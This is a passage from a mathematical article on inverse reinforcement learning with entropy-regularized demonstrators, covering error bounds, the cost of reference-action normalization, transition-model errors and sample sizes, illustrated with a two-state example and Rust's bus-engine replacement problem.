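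Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have the same exponential, $\exp(2R/(\lambda(1-\gamma)))$, in their worst-case constants. It comes from the softmax rule, which makes bad actions exponentially rare. They show that a power of $R/\lambda$ replaces it if the demonstrator's bonus is a Tsallis entropy (an alternative to the usual entropy).

This worst case is usually far too pessimistic. In the $f=-2$ column of the toy problem, rewards reach 2.693 in absolute value, which would allow a gap of 54, but the actual gap is 2.2. An assumption about $\Gamma$, or the observed frequency of the rarest action in the log, gives a much better constant than a limit on the rewards does.

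### From rewards to policies

The map in the other direction has a global constant. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, a paper motivated by the training of language models, proves that in every state

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_1,\pi_2)\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\lambda(1-\gamma)}\,\|r_1-r_2\|_\infty ,$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. The proof has two steps. If two rewards differ by at most $x$ everywhere, the soft Bellman equation shows that their soft Q-functions differ by at most $x$ plus $\gamma$ times the same difference, hence by at most $x/(1-\gamma)$. The softmax then turns a change of size $y$ in soft Q into a total variation of at most $y/(2\lambda)$.

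*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) extends the second step to other norms. It shows that at temperature 1, the softmax changes by at most half as much as its input in every $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge1$ (the family that includes the Euclidean norm and the largest absolute value). No smaller constant works, and many earlier papers had used 1. Together with the first step, this implies that no single action probability changes by more than $\|r_1-r_2\|_\infty/(2\lambda(1-\gamma))$. At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a reward error of 0.01 changes each probability by at most 0.05, however rare or common the action is. Since shaping doesn't change the policy, the bound also holds with $\|r_1-r_2\|_\infty$ replaced by the class distance in the same norm.

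A simple example shows that the horizon factor in this direction is real. Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between two states and then stays in the chosen one forever. If all rewards are zero, each state is chosen with probability 0.5. If one state instead gives a reward of 0.01 per step and the other −0.01, the difference in soft Q at the choice is $0.9\times0.02/0.1=0.18$, and the better state is chosen with probability 0.545, close to the limit of 0.55. In the other direction, from policy to reward, the same example shows how much the best shaping term can remove. The log-probabilities at the choice change by up to 0.094, but the reward classes are at most 0.01 apart in the largest-absolute-value norm, because shaping can spread a one-time difference over all later steps.

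Without the entropy bonus, the forward map from reward to policy can be discontinuous. Xu takes a state with two equally good best actions and raises the Q-value of one of them by $\varepsilon$. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives a new reward within $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$ of the old one, under which the raised action is the only optimal one in that state. A demonstrator who split evenly between the two actions under the old reward always takes the raised one under the new reward, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

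With one state and two actions, the probability $p$ of the better action changes with the reward gap at the rate $H=p(1-p)/\lambda$, which is also the information matrix. This rate never exceeds $1/(4\lambda)$, so the forward map from reward to policy is Lipschitz. The inverse map from policy to reward has the reciprocal rate $\lambda/(p(1-p))$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1 and $H$ falls to zero.

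Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this for general problems. Let $d$ be the class distance between the true and the recovered reward, and let $L$ be the demonstrator's regret under the recovered reward, entropy bonus included. They show that

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\,d^2\ \le\ L\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\eta}\,d^2 .$$

The left side gives the inverse direction, that a small regret implies a small class distance. Its constant $\sigma$ depends on the problem and can be extremely small, because the slope of the entropy grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. In the example with $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, the first demonstrator's regret under the second's reward is only 0.0000059 per step, but the class distance is 4.9.

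### The cost of a reference action

So far the target has been the class. Suppose instead that the analyst wants the normalized reward in which a reference action $a^\circ$ has a known reward $g(s)$, often zero. The formula for the reward class, applied to $a^\circ$, becomes an equation for the soft value:

$$V(s)=g(s)-\lambda\log\pi(a^\circ|s)+\gamma(PV)(s,a^\circ).$$

To solve it, the analyst has to add up $g-\lambda\log\pi(a^\circ|\cdot)$ over an infinite future in which the demonstrator always takes $a^\circ$. Errors in $\log\pi$ add up along with it. Let $x$ be the largest error in $\lambda\log\pi$ and $e$ the error in $V$. Subtracting the true equation from the estimated one gives $|e(s)|\le x+\gamma\max|e|$ in every state, so $\max|e|\le x/(1-\gamma)$. The reward of any other action is $\lambda\log\pi+V-\gamma PV$, and its error is at most

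$$x+\frac{x}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma x}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2x}{1-\gamma}.$$

Geng and colleagues have the same factor in their bound for a reference action, along with other terms that come from learning the dynamics. They write that the policy error "does not significantly accumulate or explode". That seems fair at their discount factor of 0.9, where the factor in the bound is 20, but it would be 20,000 at the monthly discount factor of 0.9999 in Rust's bus study.

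A problem with two states shows the factor at work. In each state the demonstrator can stay or move to the other state, and both actions always succeed. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, let the probability of moving be 0.8 in state 0 and 0.1 in state 1, and set the reward of staying to zero. Staying leads back to the same state, so the equation for $V$ reduces to $V(s)=-\log\pi(\text{stay}|s)/(1-\gamma)$. This is 16.09 in state 0 and 1.05 in state 1. The rewards of moving are then

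$$\log 0.8+16.09-0.9\times1.05=14.92\quad\text{and}\quad \log 0.1+1.05-0.9\times16.09=-15.73 .$$

Suppose the analyst estimates the probability of staying in state 0 as 0.22 instead of 0.20. $V$ in state 0 falls to 15.14, and the reward of moving there falls by 0.98, to 13.94. Of that drop, 0.95 comes from $V$ and 0.03 from the logarithm of the probability of moving. The reward of moving in state 1 rises by 0.86, to −14.88, even though the estimated policy in state 1 is exactly right. The class distance is 0.091, within the bound of 0.099 given by the Euclidean length of the two changes in log-probability (0.095 and −0.025). The normalized reward changes by 1.30 in the same norm, about 14 times the class distance, and nearly all of that change is shaping.

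Because the error is shaping, it mostly cancels when comparing policies under the same dynamics. Starting from state 0, always moving collects 4.01 more than always staying under the true reward and 2.93 more under the estimated reward, so the error changes the gap by 1.09. If errors of 0.98 per step all had the same sign, the total could be off by 9.8.

The factor also depends heavily on the reference. The next table gives the rewards before and after the same estimation error under three rules.

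| Rule | State 0 | State 1 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay = 0 (reward of moving) | 14.92 → 13.94 | −15.73 → −14.88 | 0.98 |
| Move = 0 (reward of staying) | −0.40 → −0.29 | 1.21 → 1.22 | 0.11 |
| Sum to zero (reward of moving) | 0.56 → 0.49 | −0.97 → −0.95 | 0.08 |

When staying is the reference action, the hypothetical demonstrator remains in state 0 forever, and the same error of 0.095 occurs at every step. When moving is the reference, the demonstrator alternates between the states, and a smaller error of 0.025 occurs at every other step. The superintendent's problem falls between these two cases. With "keep" as the reference, estimating the probability of keeping a worn engine as 0.52 instead of 0.50 lowers the recovered reward for replacing one from 0.96 to 0.82. This drop of 0.14 is about 3.5 times the largest error in the log-probabilities.

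The full factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$ is still attainable, at least in the limit of small errors. Suppose the demonstrator in the same two-state example stays with probability 0.5 in both states. With the reward for staying fixed at zero, the reward for moving is also zero. If the estimated probabilities of staying are 0.51 in state 0 and 0.49 in state 1, the largest error in a log-probability is 0.0202, and the bound on the reward error is 0.404. The estimated rewards for moving are −0.400 in state 0 and 0.400 in state 1. The class distance is 0.03.

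Fixing the value function of a reference policy instead does not avoid the problem. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this amounts to fixing that policy's average reward in each state, so the same errors add up.

Averaging over the demonstrator's own state-action frequencies does not help either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the root-mean-square error of a normalized reward. With known dynamics, the bound is the root-mean-square error of $\log\hat\pi$ times

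$$\sqrt{C}\,\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C'}}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability for an action to the demonstrator's, and $C'$ is $C$ times a penalty for states that the reference policy visits more often than the demonstrator does. In the two-state example with "stay" as the reference, both are 5, because the demonstrator stays in state 0 only one time in five. The error in the log-policy is 0.016, the bound on the error in the normalized reward is 0.76, and the actual error is 0.39. The least-squares reward changes by at most 0.016 in this norm, because the projection that removes shaping does not amplify policy error, as Belomestny and colleagues note.

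The paper therefore recommends a reference action that the demonstrator chooses often. This is good advice if the normalization is only a convention, in which case the sum-to-zero rule would also have been better here than setting the reward for staying to zero. But if staying really is worth zero to this demonstrator, switching to another rule would mean giving up the true reward. The error of 0.98 is then an error about what the demonstrator values, and reducing it requires a better estimate of how often the demonstrator stays.

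## How an error in the transition probabilities enters

Suppose that the analyst knows the policy exactly but has the wrong transition probabilities $P$. In the formula for the reward class, $\lambda\log\pi+f-\gamma Pf$, the error enters only through the last term. If $V$ is the demonstrator's soft value, $\gamma PV$ is the discounted future value the demonstrator expects from today's action, and the analyst has to subtract it to find today's reward. With the wrong $P$, the analyst therefore gets the wrong reward for a given $V$. The analyst is also mistaken about which rewards are equivalent, because the changes in reward that leave behavior unchanged are those of the form $f-\gamma Pf$, where $f$ is any function of the state.

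### A move that sometimes fails

In the two-state example with staying worth zero, the soft values are 16.09 in state 0 and 1.05 in state 1. Suppose that the analyst thinks a move from state 0 always succeeds, when in fact it fails 5% of the time and leaves the demonstrator in state 0. The analyst's soft values are still right, because they depend only on what happens after staying. But a failed move leaves the demonstrator in the state with the higher value, so moving is better for the future than the analyst thinks, and the recovered reward for it is too high by

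$$0.9\times0.05\times15.04=0.68 .$$

The analyst reports 14.92, but the true reward is 14.25. Comparing the result with the demonstrations does not reveal the mistake, because in a simulator built on the wrong transition law, the recovered reward exactly reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities of moving, 0.8 in state 0 and 0.1 in state 1. In the real environment, an agent that is soft-optimal for this reward moves with probability 0.82 in state 0 and 0.16 in state 1.

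Shaping explains less of this error than it did of the policy error. Under the true dynamics, the class distance between the recovered and true rewards is 0.35, about half of the 0.68 change in the normalized reward. For the policy error in the same example, the class distance was only 7% of the corresponding change.

The error in the recovered reward is much larger if the analyst is wrong about the reference action. Suppose that moves always succeed but that 5% of attempts to stay in state 0 end in state 1. The analyst computes a soft value of 16.09 for state 0 by adding up rewards as if the agent could stay there forever, but the true value is 11.43. The recovered reward for moving is therefore too high by 4.67 in state 0 and too low by 4.20 in state 1.

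In general, let $x$ be the largest value of $\gamma\,|(\hat P-P)V|$ over states and actions, where $\hat P$ is the estimated transition law. If the analyst has the correct $V$, as in the first case, the reward error is at most $x$. If the analyst must solve for $V$ using $\hat P$, the error in $V$ can reach $x/(1-\gamma)$ and the reward error can reach $2x/(1-\gamma)$, the same factor as for policy errors.

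One can learn the expected totals under the reference policy directly, by regression on the observed next states, without estimating $P$. For this approach, the bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* has a separate term for the regression error. A log with too few slips still distorts the regression, just as it distorts an estimate of $P$.

### Classes that drift apart without limit

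Two analysts who agree on the policy but not on the transition law $P$ have different reward classes. Both classes contain the log-policy reward, which does not depend on $P$. The remaining question is how far apart the classes can be elsewhere.

In the example with failing moves, the two shaping terms for the same $f$ differ only in the entry for moving in state 0, by $0.045\,(f(0)-f(1))$. Shaping under the true law can remove about half of this difference, leaving $0.023\,|f(0)-f(1)|$ in the Euclidean norm. This is 0.35 for the soft values above, 23 if the two values differ by 1,000, and 23,000 if they differ by a million. The definition of the class does not limit $f$, so the Hausdorff distance between the classes is infinite, even though the two laws differ in only one probability, by 0.05. It would also be infinite if they differed by 0.0001. The classes are like two planes that cross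 at a small angle, close together near the crossing and arbitrarily far apart elsewhere.

The argument works whenever the two laws have different shaping directions. They don't if actions have no effect on the next state under either law, because shaping can then add any function of the state to the reward, whatever the transition probabilities are. The two classes are then the same.

So a finite bound needs a limit on something. The simplest choice is to limit the soft values, so that $f$ never differs by more than $D$ between two states. One can then pair each reward in one class with the reward in the other that has the same $f$, which gives a Hausdorff distance of at most

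$$e=\lambda\max_{s,a}|\log\hat\pi-\log\pi|+\gamma\,\frac D2\,\max_{s,a}\|\hat P(\cdot|s,a)-P(\cdot|s,a)\|_1 .$$

The factor $D/2$ appears because the errors in a row of $\hat P$ sum to zero, so a constant added to $f$ has no effect. In the example, the policy is correct, $D$ is 15.04 and the $\ell_1$ error (the sum of absolute differences) is 0.1, which gives 0.68 again.

A more natural restriction limits the rewards themselves, say to between $-R$ and $R$. Soft values then differ by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$, but the partner of an allowed reward may not be allowed. Metelli and colleagues construct a ten-step problem with a badly wrong transition law in which rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the partner reaches −9. They therefore divide the partner by 1 plus its largest difference from the original reward. The divisor is 10 in this example, and only slightly above 1 when the two laws are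 very close. Dividing does not change the behavior of a demonstrator who always takes a best action. Their bound on the Hausdorff distance is $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest product of the steps remaining and the $\ell_1$ error, plus a penalty if the analyst is wrong about which actions the demonstrator takes. With ten steps, an $\ell_1$ error of 0.01 and the right actions, the distance is at most about 0.18.

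For a soft-optimal demonstrator, one can bring the partner within the limits by shrinking $f$, which moves the partner toward the log-policy reward without leaving the class. Dividing the reward does not work, because at a fixed temperature smaller rewards make the demonstrator choose more randomly. If every log-policy reward is at most $L$ in absolute value, and $L<R$, shrinking $f$ just enough gives a partner within the limits at a distance of at most $2eR/(R-L)$. In the two-state example $L$ is 2.30, so with $R=16$ the bound is about $2.3e$. If $L$ is larger than $R$, the argument fails, and a small error in $P$ might leave no allowed reward.

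### The least-squares reward

Without any limit on $f$, an analyst can still compare single rewards picked by a rule. The least-squares reward is what remains of the log-policy reward after a projection removes all shaping. This projection depends on $P$, so a wrong law removes the wrong directions. Belomestny and colleagues bound the resulting root-mean-square error by

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\|\hat P-P\|\;\|\lambda\log\hat\pi\| ,$$

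where all averages use the demonstrator's own frequencies, and $\|\hat P-P\|$ is the largest root-mean-square difference between $\hat Pf$ and $Pf$ over functions $f$ with a root mean square of 1.

A shaping term $f-\gamma Pf$ is at least $1-\gamma$ times as large as $f$, so if the term has size 1, $f$ has size at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing $P$ by $\hat P$ then moves the term by at most $\gamma\|\hat P-P\|/(1-\gamma)$, so every shaping term of size 1 under one law is within this distance of a shaping term under the other. Belomestny and colleagues add the two distances, from $P$ to $\hat P$ and back. The two parts of the error are perpendicular, so the larger distance is enough, and the factor is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 instead of 18 at $\gamma=0.9$.

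For the failing moves, the original bound is 0.63, but the actual error is 0.012 and no single reward changes by more than 0.04. The demonstrator tries to move from state 0 in only 9% of all steps, and the states' least-squares soft values differ by about 1 instead of 15. An analyst who is unsure about the dynamics and has no reason to believe that staying is worth zero would do better to report the least-squares reward.

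### What it costs to learn the dynamics

In the first version of the example, the error in the reward for moving is 13.5 times the error in the estimated failure rate. To estimate this reward to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the analyst needs about 3,300 attempted moves from state 0. The demonstrator spends most of his time in state 1, so a log needs about 36,000 decisions to include that many attempts.

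It takes fewer observations if the analyst can choose them. A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, action and time step that the analyst asks about. In the setting of Metelli and colleagues, the analyst can also ask for the demonstrator's action there. For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ time steps, they prove that any method that gets the whole feasible set to within $\varepsilon$ in Hausdorff distance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, needs on the order of

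$$\frac{T^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

samples in the worst case. If the transition law is the same at every time step, $T^3$ becomes $T^2$. A method that samples every combination equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

The extra $S$ in the brackets comes from recovering the whole set. For one fixed value function, the error in its expected next value shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ samples, however many next states there are. But the feasible set contains rewards for many value functions, and one of them will have high values where the estimated probabilities are too high and low values where they are too low. Its error is proportional to the $\ell_1$ error, which is about $\sqrt{S/n}$. Metelli and co-authors, in their 2021 work on discounted problems, compared the sets only at one reference reward each, and a sample size of order $\gamma^2SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$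 was enough, with no second factor of $S$.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ in size. For 10 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=1/32$, the lower bound is about 12,600 samples and the upper bound is about 3.6 billion. The bounds are useful for comparing problems, but they are too far apart to determine how much data to collect.

The analyst needs very few observations of the demonstrator in this setting. Since he always takes a best action, the analyst only has to find out which actions he ever takes. If each of those actions has probability at least 10% in a given state, 44 visits to that state are enough to see any given one of them with 99% probability, regardless of $\varepsilon$.

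A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action sometimes, so only the frequencies of his actions carry information about his reward. Estimating the logarithm of a probability of 0.1 to within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 visits to the state, and the number grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. By comparison, 44 visits are enough to see the action at least once with 99% probability. The frequencies determine the reward up to one free number per state. If a demonstrator never takes some action, its reward remains largely undetermined, because the action could be slightly worse or much worse than the one he takes.

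### Data collected in advance

Usually the analyst has a log but no simulator. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) studies this case for a demonstrator who always takes optimal actions. The states in the log come from some policy, which may not be the demonstrator's, and the log records the demonstrator's action in each state.

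One method estimates $P$ from frequencies and then subtracts a penalty from each recovered reward. The penalty is large for state-action pairs that are rare in the log, so with high probability no recovered reward exceeds the true one. This matters because an agent that maximizes an estimated reward tends to choose pairs whose reward is overestimated.

They need on the order of $T^4SC^\star\log N/\varepsilon^2$ logged episodes. The coverage coefficient $C^\star$ is the average ratio between how often the policy of interest visits a state-action pair and how often the logging policy does. The factor $\log N$ measures how many value functions the analyst wants to allow for, and is at most about $S$. Apart from $\log N$, the rate resembles the one for finding a good policy offline when the reward is known, which suggests that recovering the reward is not much harder.

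If the log comes from the demonstrator himself, $C^\star=1$ and the required sample size falls to order $T^3S\log N/\varepsilon^2$. But the error measure also becomes weaker. It compares the total rewards of the demonstrator's own policy under the two reward functions, so it does not detect errors in the rewards of actions he never takes. For those actions, the only guarantee is that the estimated reward is not too high.

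More data from the same source would not help with those actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that the feasible set is not learnable if the log misses some state-action pairs, even with infinitely many episodes. They propose learning two other sets. The first contains the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior under every possibility for the unseen transitions, and the second contains those that fit under at least one. The true feasible set contains the first and is contained in the second.

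For example, suppose a superintendent always replaces worn engines, so nobody knows what happens to a worn engine that he keeps. Under one candidate reward, covering two months, replacing costs 3, keeping costs 1, and in the second month a fresh engine is worth 5 and a worn one nothing. Replacing yields 2. If a kept engine stays worn, keeping yields −1 and the candidate fits his behavior. If a kept engine became fresh, keeping would yield 4 and the candidate would not fit. The candidate is therefore in the larger set but not in the smaller one. If keeping cost 3 or more, it would be in both.

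Lazzati and colleagues allow rewards of any size and instead avoid infinite distances by dividing the difference between two rewards by the largest reward in either. In the two-state example, the mismatch between the classes grows without limit, but so do the rewards, and the ratio of the two stays near 0.02. The logging policy must have some chance of taking the demonstrator's action in every state he visits. Under this condition, the number of logged episodes needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the rarest state the demonstrator visits and, again, not on $\varepsilon$. One version of their method adds a safety margin so that the two estimated sets enclose the true one with high probability, but this version requires more data.

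Soft-optimal demonstrators make coverage easier because they sometimes take every action. A long enough log of their behavior therefore covers all actions in the states they reach, though it covers rare actions slowly. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies such demonstrators. Its method first learns a model of the dynamics from a set of transitions, then looks for the reward whose soft-optimal policy in this model makes the demonstrations most likely. A penalty on poorly known state-action pairs keeps the policy away from them.

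To make the computation feasible, they maximize an approximate likelihood. It differs from the exact one by at most a constant times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average $\ell_1$ error of the estimated transition probabilities, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair. The estimates can therefore be arbitrarily wrong at pairs the demonstrator never visits without affecting this bound. They need on the order of $|\Omega|\,S_E\log(|\Omega|/\delta)/\big((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ transitions, where $\Omega$ is the set of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits and $S_E$ is the number of distinct states in those pairs. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, $\Omega$ includes every action in each visited state, so the saving comes only from the states the demonstrator never visits.

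This guarantee covers the likelihood but not the reward. Both likelihoods are for policies that are soft-optimal in the learned model, so Zeng and colleagues compare with the reward that fits best in that model, which may not be the true one. In the two-state example, an analyst whose model assumes that moves never fail gets the highest possible likelihood with a reward of 14.92 for moving, and the likelihood does not show the error of 0.68. If the reward has only a few parameters, a wrong model will often fit worse, which gives the analyst some warning.

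### Opponents as part of the dynamics

In a game, the other players are part of each player's environment, so an error about an opponent's policy acts much like an error in the transition probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which every player has an entropy bonus. A player's choices then reveal only each action's reward averaged over the opponent's actions. If the opponent picks each of two actions half the time, an action that gives a reward of 2 against one and 0 against the other looks the same as an action that always gives 1. Recovering the reward for a particular pair of actions requires dividing by the opponent's probability, which makes errors larger when the opponent rarely takes the action. In their error bound, the factor is one over the product of the true and estimated probabilities,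 or about 100 if both are 0.1. Their sample size grows with the fourth power of the inverse of the smallest probability, so halving this probability multiplies the sample size by 16. For competitive games with linear features, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) bounds the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reward sets, and the required number of samples rises when the features are nearly redundant.

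The entropy bonus does not guarantee a single equilibrium (a set of policies that are each optimal against the others) at every temperature, although Freihaut and Ramponi add it because they expect it to. In their stag hunt, two players each get 3 if both hunt a stag, 1 if both hunt a hare, and nothing otherwise. At $\lambda=0.25$, there is an equilibrium in which both hunt the stag 99.999% of the time and another in which they do so 2.8% of the time. An analyst who knew the rewards exactly would still not know which of the two to expect.

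## Counting demonstrations in a small finite problem

When the states and actions fit in a table, the analyst can estimate the demonstrator's policy by counting, without assuming anything about the form of the reward. The amount of demonstration data needed to estimate the log-policy reward depends on how often the data visit each state and on the probability of the least likely action.

### From a log to a reward

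The procedure has four steps.

1. For each state, count the visits $N(s)$ and the visits $N(s,a)$ on which the demonstrator took action $a$.
2. Smooth the counts, for example by adding 1/2 to each, and divide by their sum to get $\hat\pi(a|s)$. Smoothing keeps every estimated probability above zero.
3. Take logarithms. The estimated log-policy reward is $\lambda\log\hat\pi(a|s)$.
4. If the purpose calls for a particular member of the class, normalize. Only this step needs the transition probabilities.

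Suppose the superintendent replaced the engine in 2 of the 20 logged months when it was fresh and in 10 of the 18 when it was worn. Adding 1/2 to each count gives the following estimates at $\lambda=1$.

| Engine and action | Count | Estimated probability | Estimated reward | True log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, keep | 18 | 0.881 | −0.127 | −0.105 |
| Fresh, replace | 2 | 0.119 | −2.128 | −2.303 |
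| Worn, keep | 8 | 0.447 | −0.804 | −0.693 |
| Worn, replace | 10 | 0.553 | −0.593 | −0.693 |

The largest error is 0.17. If the analyst knows the transition probabilities and sets the reward for keeping to zero, the estimated reward for replacing a worn engine is 1.32, while the true reward is 0.96. This error of 0.36 is the largest among the estimated rewards.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the log-policy reward is, up to scale, the average of all rewards in the class whose soft values lie between $-C$ and $C$. Each of these rewards is $\lambda\log\pi+f-\gamma Pf$ for some $f$ in a cube centered at zero, so the average $f$ is zero and the shaping term averages to zero. An analyst with no reason to prefer one member of the class could therefore reasonably report the log-policy reward.

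Normalizing with a reference action creates another data problem. The regression on observed next states, which avoids estimating the transition probabilities, can use only the steps on which the demonstrator took that action, as in the methods Kang describes. If the reference is "replace", the regression excludes nine out of ten of the superintendent's months with a fresh engine.

### Visits needed in each state

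Let $p$ be the probability of an action in a given state, and let $n$ be the number of visits to that state. The observed frequency of the action has standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the approximate standard error of the estimated log-probability, $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$.

A guarantee for all $SA$ entries of the table at once needs a bound on the relative error. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that the frequency misses $p$ by more than a fraction $x$ of $p$ is at most $2e^{-npx^2/3}$ when $x\le1$. For $x\le 1/2$, the logarithm is then off by at most $2x$. Setting $2\lambda x=\varepsilon$ and dividing the allowed failure probability $\delta$ equally among the entries gives

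$$n\ \ge\ \frac{12\,\lambda^2}{\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2SA}{\delta}\qquad(\varepsilon\le\lambda).$$

With this many visits to every state, every entry of the estimated log-policy reward is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The class distance, measured by the largest absolute value, is then also at most $\varepsilon$.

The number of demonstrations needed grows as $1/\pi_{\min}$, although squaring the worst-case constant $\lambda/\pi_{\min}$ would suggest $1/\pi_{\min}^2$. If the smallest action probability is 0.001, these factors are 1,000 and 1,000,000. The first power is correct because the estimated frequency of a rare action has a small absolute error. For the same number of visits, the standard error at $p=0.001$ is about 16 times smaller than at $p=0.5$.

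In the toy problem, with $\lambda=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 61,000 visits to each state, whereas the standard error gave the earlier figure of 3,500. The formula has the right dependence on each quantity, but the standard error is better for planning a study, provided the rare action will appear at least a few dozen times.

If the target is a normalized reward, normalizing multiplies the error by some factor, and the number of visits needed grows by the square of that factor. At $\gamma=0.9$, the number of visits grows 400-fold in the worst case and about 12-fold for the superintendent with "keep" as the reference.

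### From visits to logs

The analyst usually collects whole logs and cannot order visits to a chosen state. Lazzati and Metelli handle this by counting only the first visit to each state in each log. Different logs are independent, so the actions at these first visits are independent too. Let $p_{\min}$ be the probability that the rarest state appears at least once in a log. They state that, with probability $1-\delta$, the largest error is at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of logs is at least

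$$\frac{16\,\lambda^2}{p_{\min}\,\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log^2\frac{4SA}{\delta}.$$

(They leave out $\lambda$ because they measure the reward in units of it. In place of $\pi_{\min}$, they use a floor that the analyst sets below every true probability.) Their proof does not quite establish the stated count. It combines the constant $1/\pi_{\min}$ with a bound on the frequency error that does not depend on how rare the action is, so $\pi_{\min}^2$ appears in the denominator. The count is still sufficient, because the Chernoff argument above supplies the missing factor and fits within their constants.

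Each log must have at least as many steps as there are states. If a demonstrator can reach a state, they can reach it by a path that never repeats a state, so a log of this length has some chance of containing that path. Longer logs raise $p_{\min}$ but use more steps. Suppose that each of the superintendent's logs starts with a fresh engine, and that a worn engine appears within two months with probability 0.45 and within three months with probability 0.70. Observing one first visit to a worn engine then takes, on average, 4.4 months of records if the logs last two months, 4.3 if they last three, and 12 if they last a year.

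Counting every visit takes less data than counting only first visits. In one long log, the superintendent has a worn engine in 9 of every 19 months, or about once every 2.1 months. Lazzati and Metelli say that they would count all visits in practice and use first visits only to simplify the analysis.

If we count all visits, the observations may be dependent, because the action in one month affects the state in the next. But we can imagine that the demonstrator draws a long list of independent actions for each state in advance and uses the next entry on each visit. The frequencies among the first $n$ entries then behave like those from $n$ independent draws. The path through the states only determines how many entries he uses, so a guarantee that covers every possible $n$ is enough, and this adds only a logarithmic factor.

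Dependence between steps therefore mainly affects the number of visits to each state. If the state switches between two values with probability 0.01 per step, a log of 100 steps stays in its starting state with probability 0.37, and then contains no information about the other state. Even in a log of 9,900 steps, the share of time in each state is about as uncertain as the average of 100 coin flips, so the number of visits to one state could easily be 4,000 or 5,900.

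Belomestny and colleagues account for this with the mixing time $\tau$, roughly the number of steps until the demonstrator's position no longer depends on where it started. For a table with known transition probabilities, their bound on the mean-square error of the least-squares reward is of order $\lambda^2SA\,\tau/N$ up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the total number of steps. The bound depends on the smallest action probability only through logarithms.

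This happens because the mean-square error weights each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. The squared error of a log-probability is about $(1-p)/(np)$, and the weight cancels the $p$ in the denominator. Summing over all states and actions gives $\lambda^2S(A-1)/N$, and removing the shaping part cannot increase it. For the superintendent this is $2/N$, so 200 months give a root-mean-square error of about 0.1. Estimating the reward for replacing a fresh engine with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,700 months, which is the sample size to plan for if rare actions matter.

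### How random the demonstrator should be

With two actions in a state, the quantity of interest is the action gap $\Gamma$, which the analyst estimates as $\hat\Gamma=\lambda\log\big(\hat p/(1-\hat p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. The slope of the log-odds is $1/(p(1-p))$, so the standard error is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Since $1/(p(1-p))=2+e^{\Gamma/\lambda}+e^{-\Gamma/\lambda}$, a standard error of one tenth of the gap requires

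$$n=100\,\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\Gamma}\Big)^2\big(2+e^{\Gamma/\lambda}+e^{-\Gamma/\lambda}\big)$$

visits.

| $\Gamma/\lambda$ | Probability of the better action | Visits for a standard error of $0.1\,\Gamma$ | Expected appearances of the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 40,100 | 19,050 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1,700 | 643 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 509 | 137 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 228 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 602 | 4 |
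| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 1 |

It takes many visits to measure how far a nearly indifferent demonstrator's action frequencies are from one half. A nearly certain demonstrator also takes many visits, because the information about the size of the gap comes only from its rare choices of the worse action. The fewest visits are needed in between, at $\Gamma/\lambda\approx2.4$, where the demonstrator takes the better action 92% of the time.

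The optimal temperature is $\lambda\approx0.42\,\Gamma$. This is lower than the $0.78\,\Gamma$ that minimizes $\lambda/\pi_{\min}$ because that calculation held the error in the estimated probability constant. With a fixed number of visits, the error shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1, which partly offsets the steeper logarithm.

The last row of the table is misleading. In 22,000 visits, the worse action is expected to appear once. With probability 0.37 it never appears, and the estimated gap is then infinite. The standard error comes from a linear approximation to the logarithm, which is useless when the count is likely to be 0, 1 or 2. It takes about 101,000 visits to have a 99% chance of seeing the action at least once. The row for $\Gamma/\lambda=5$ is already doubtful, with four expected appearances and a 2% chance of none.

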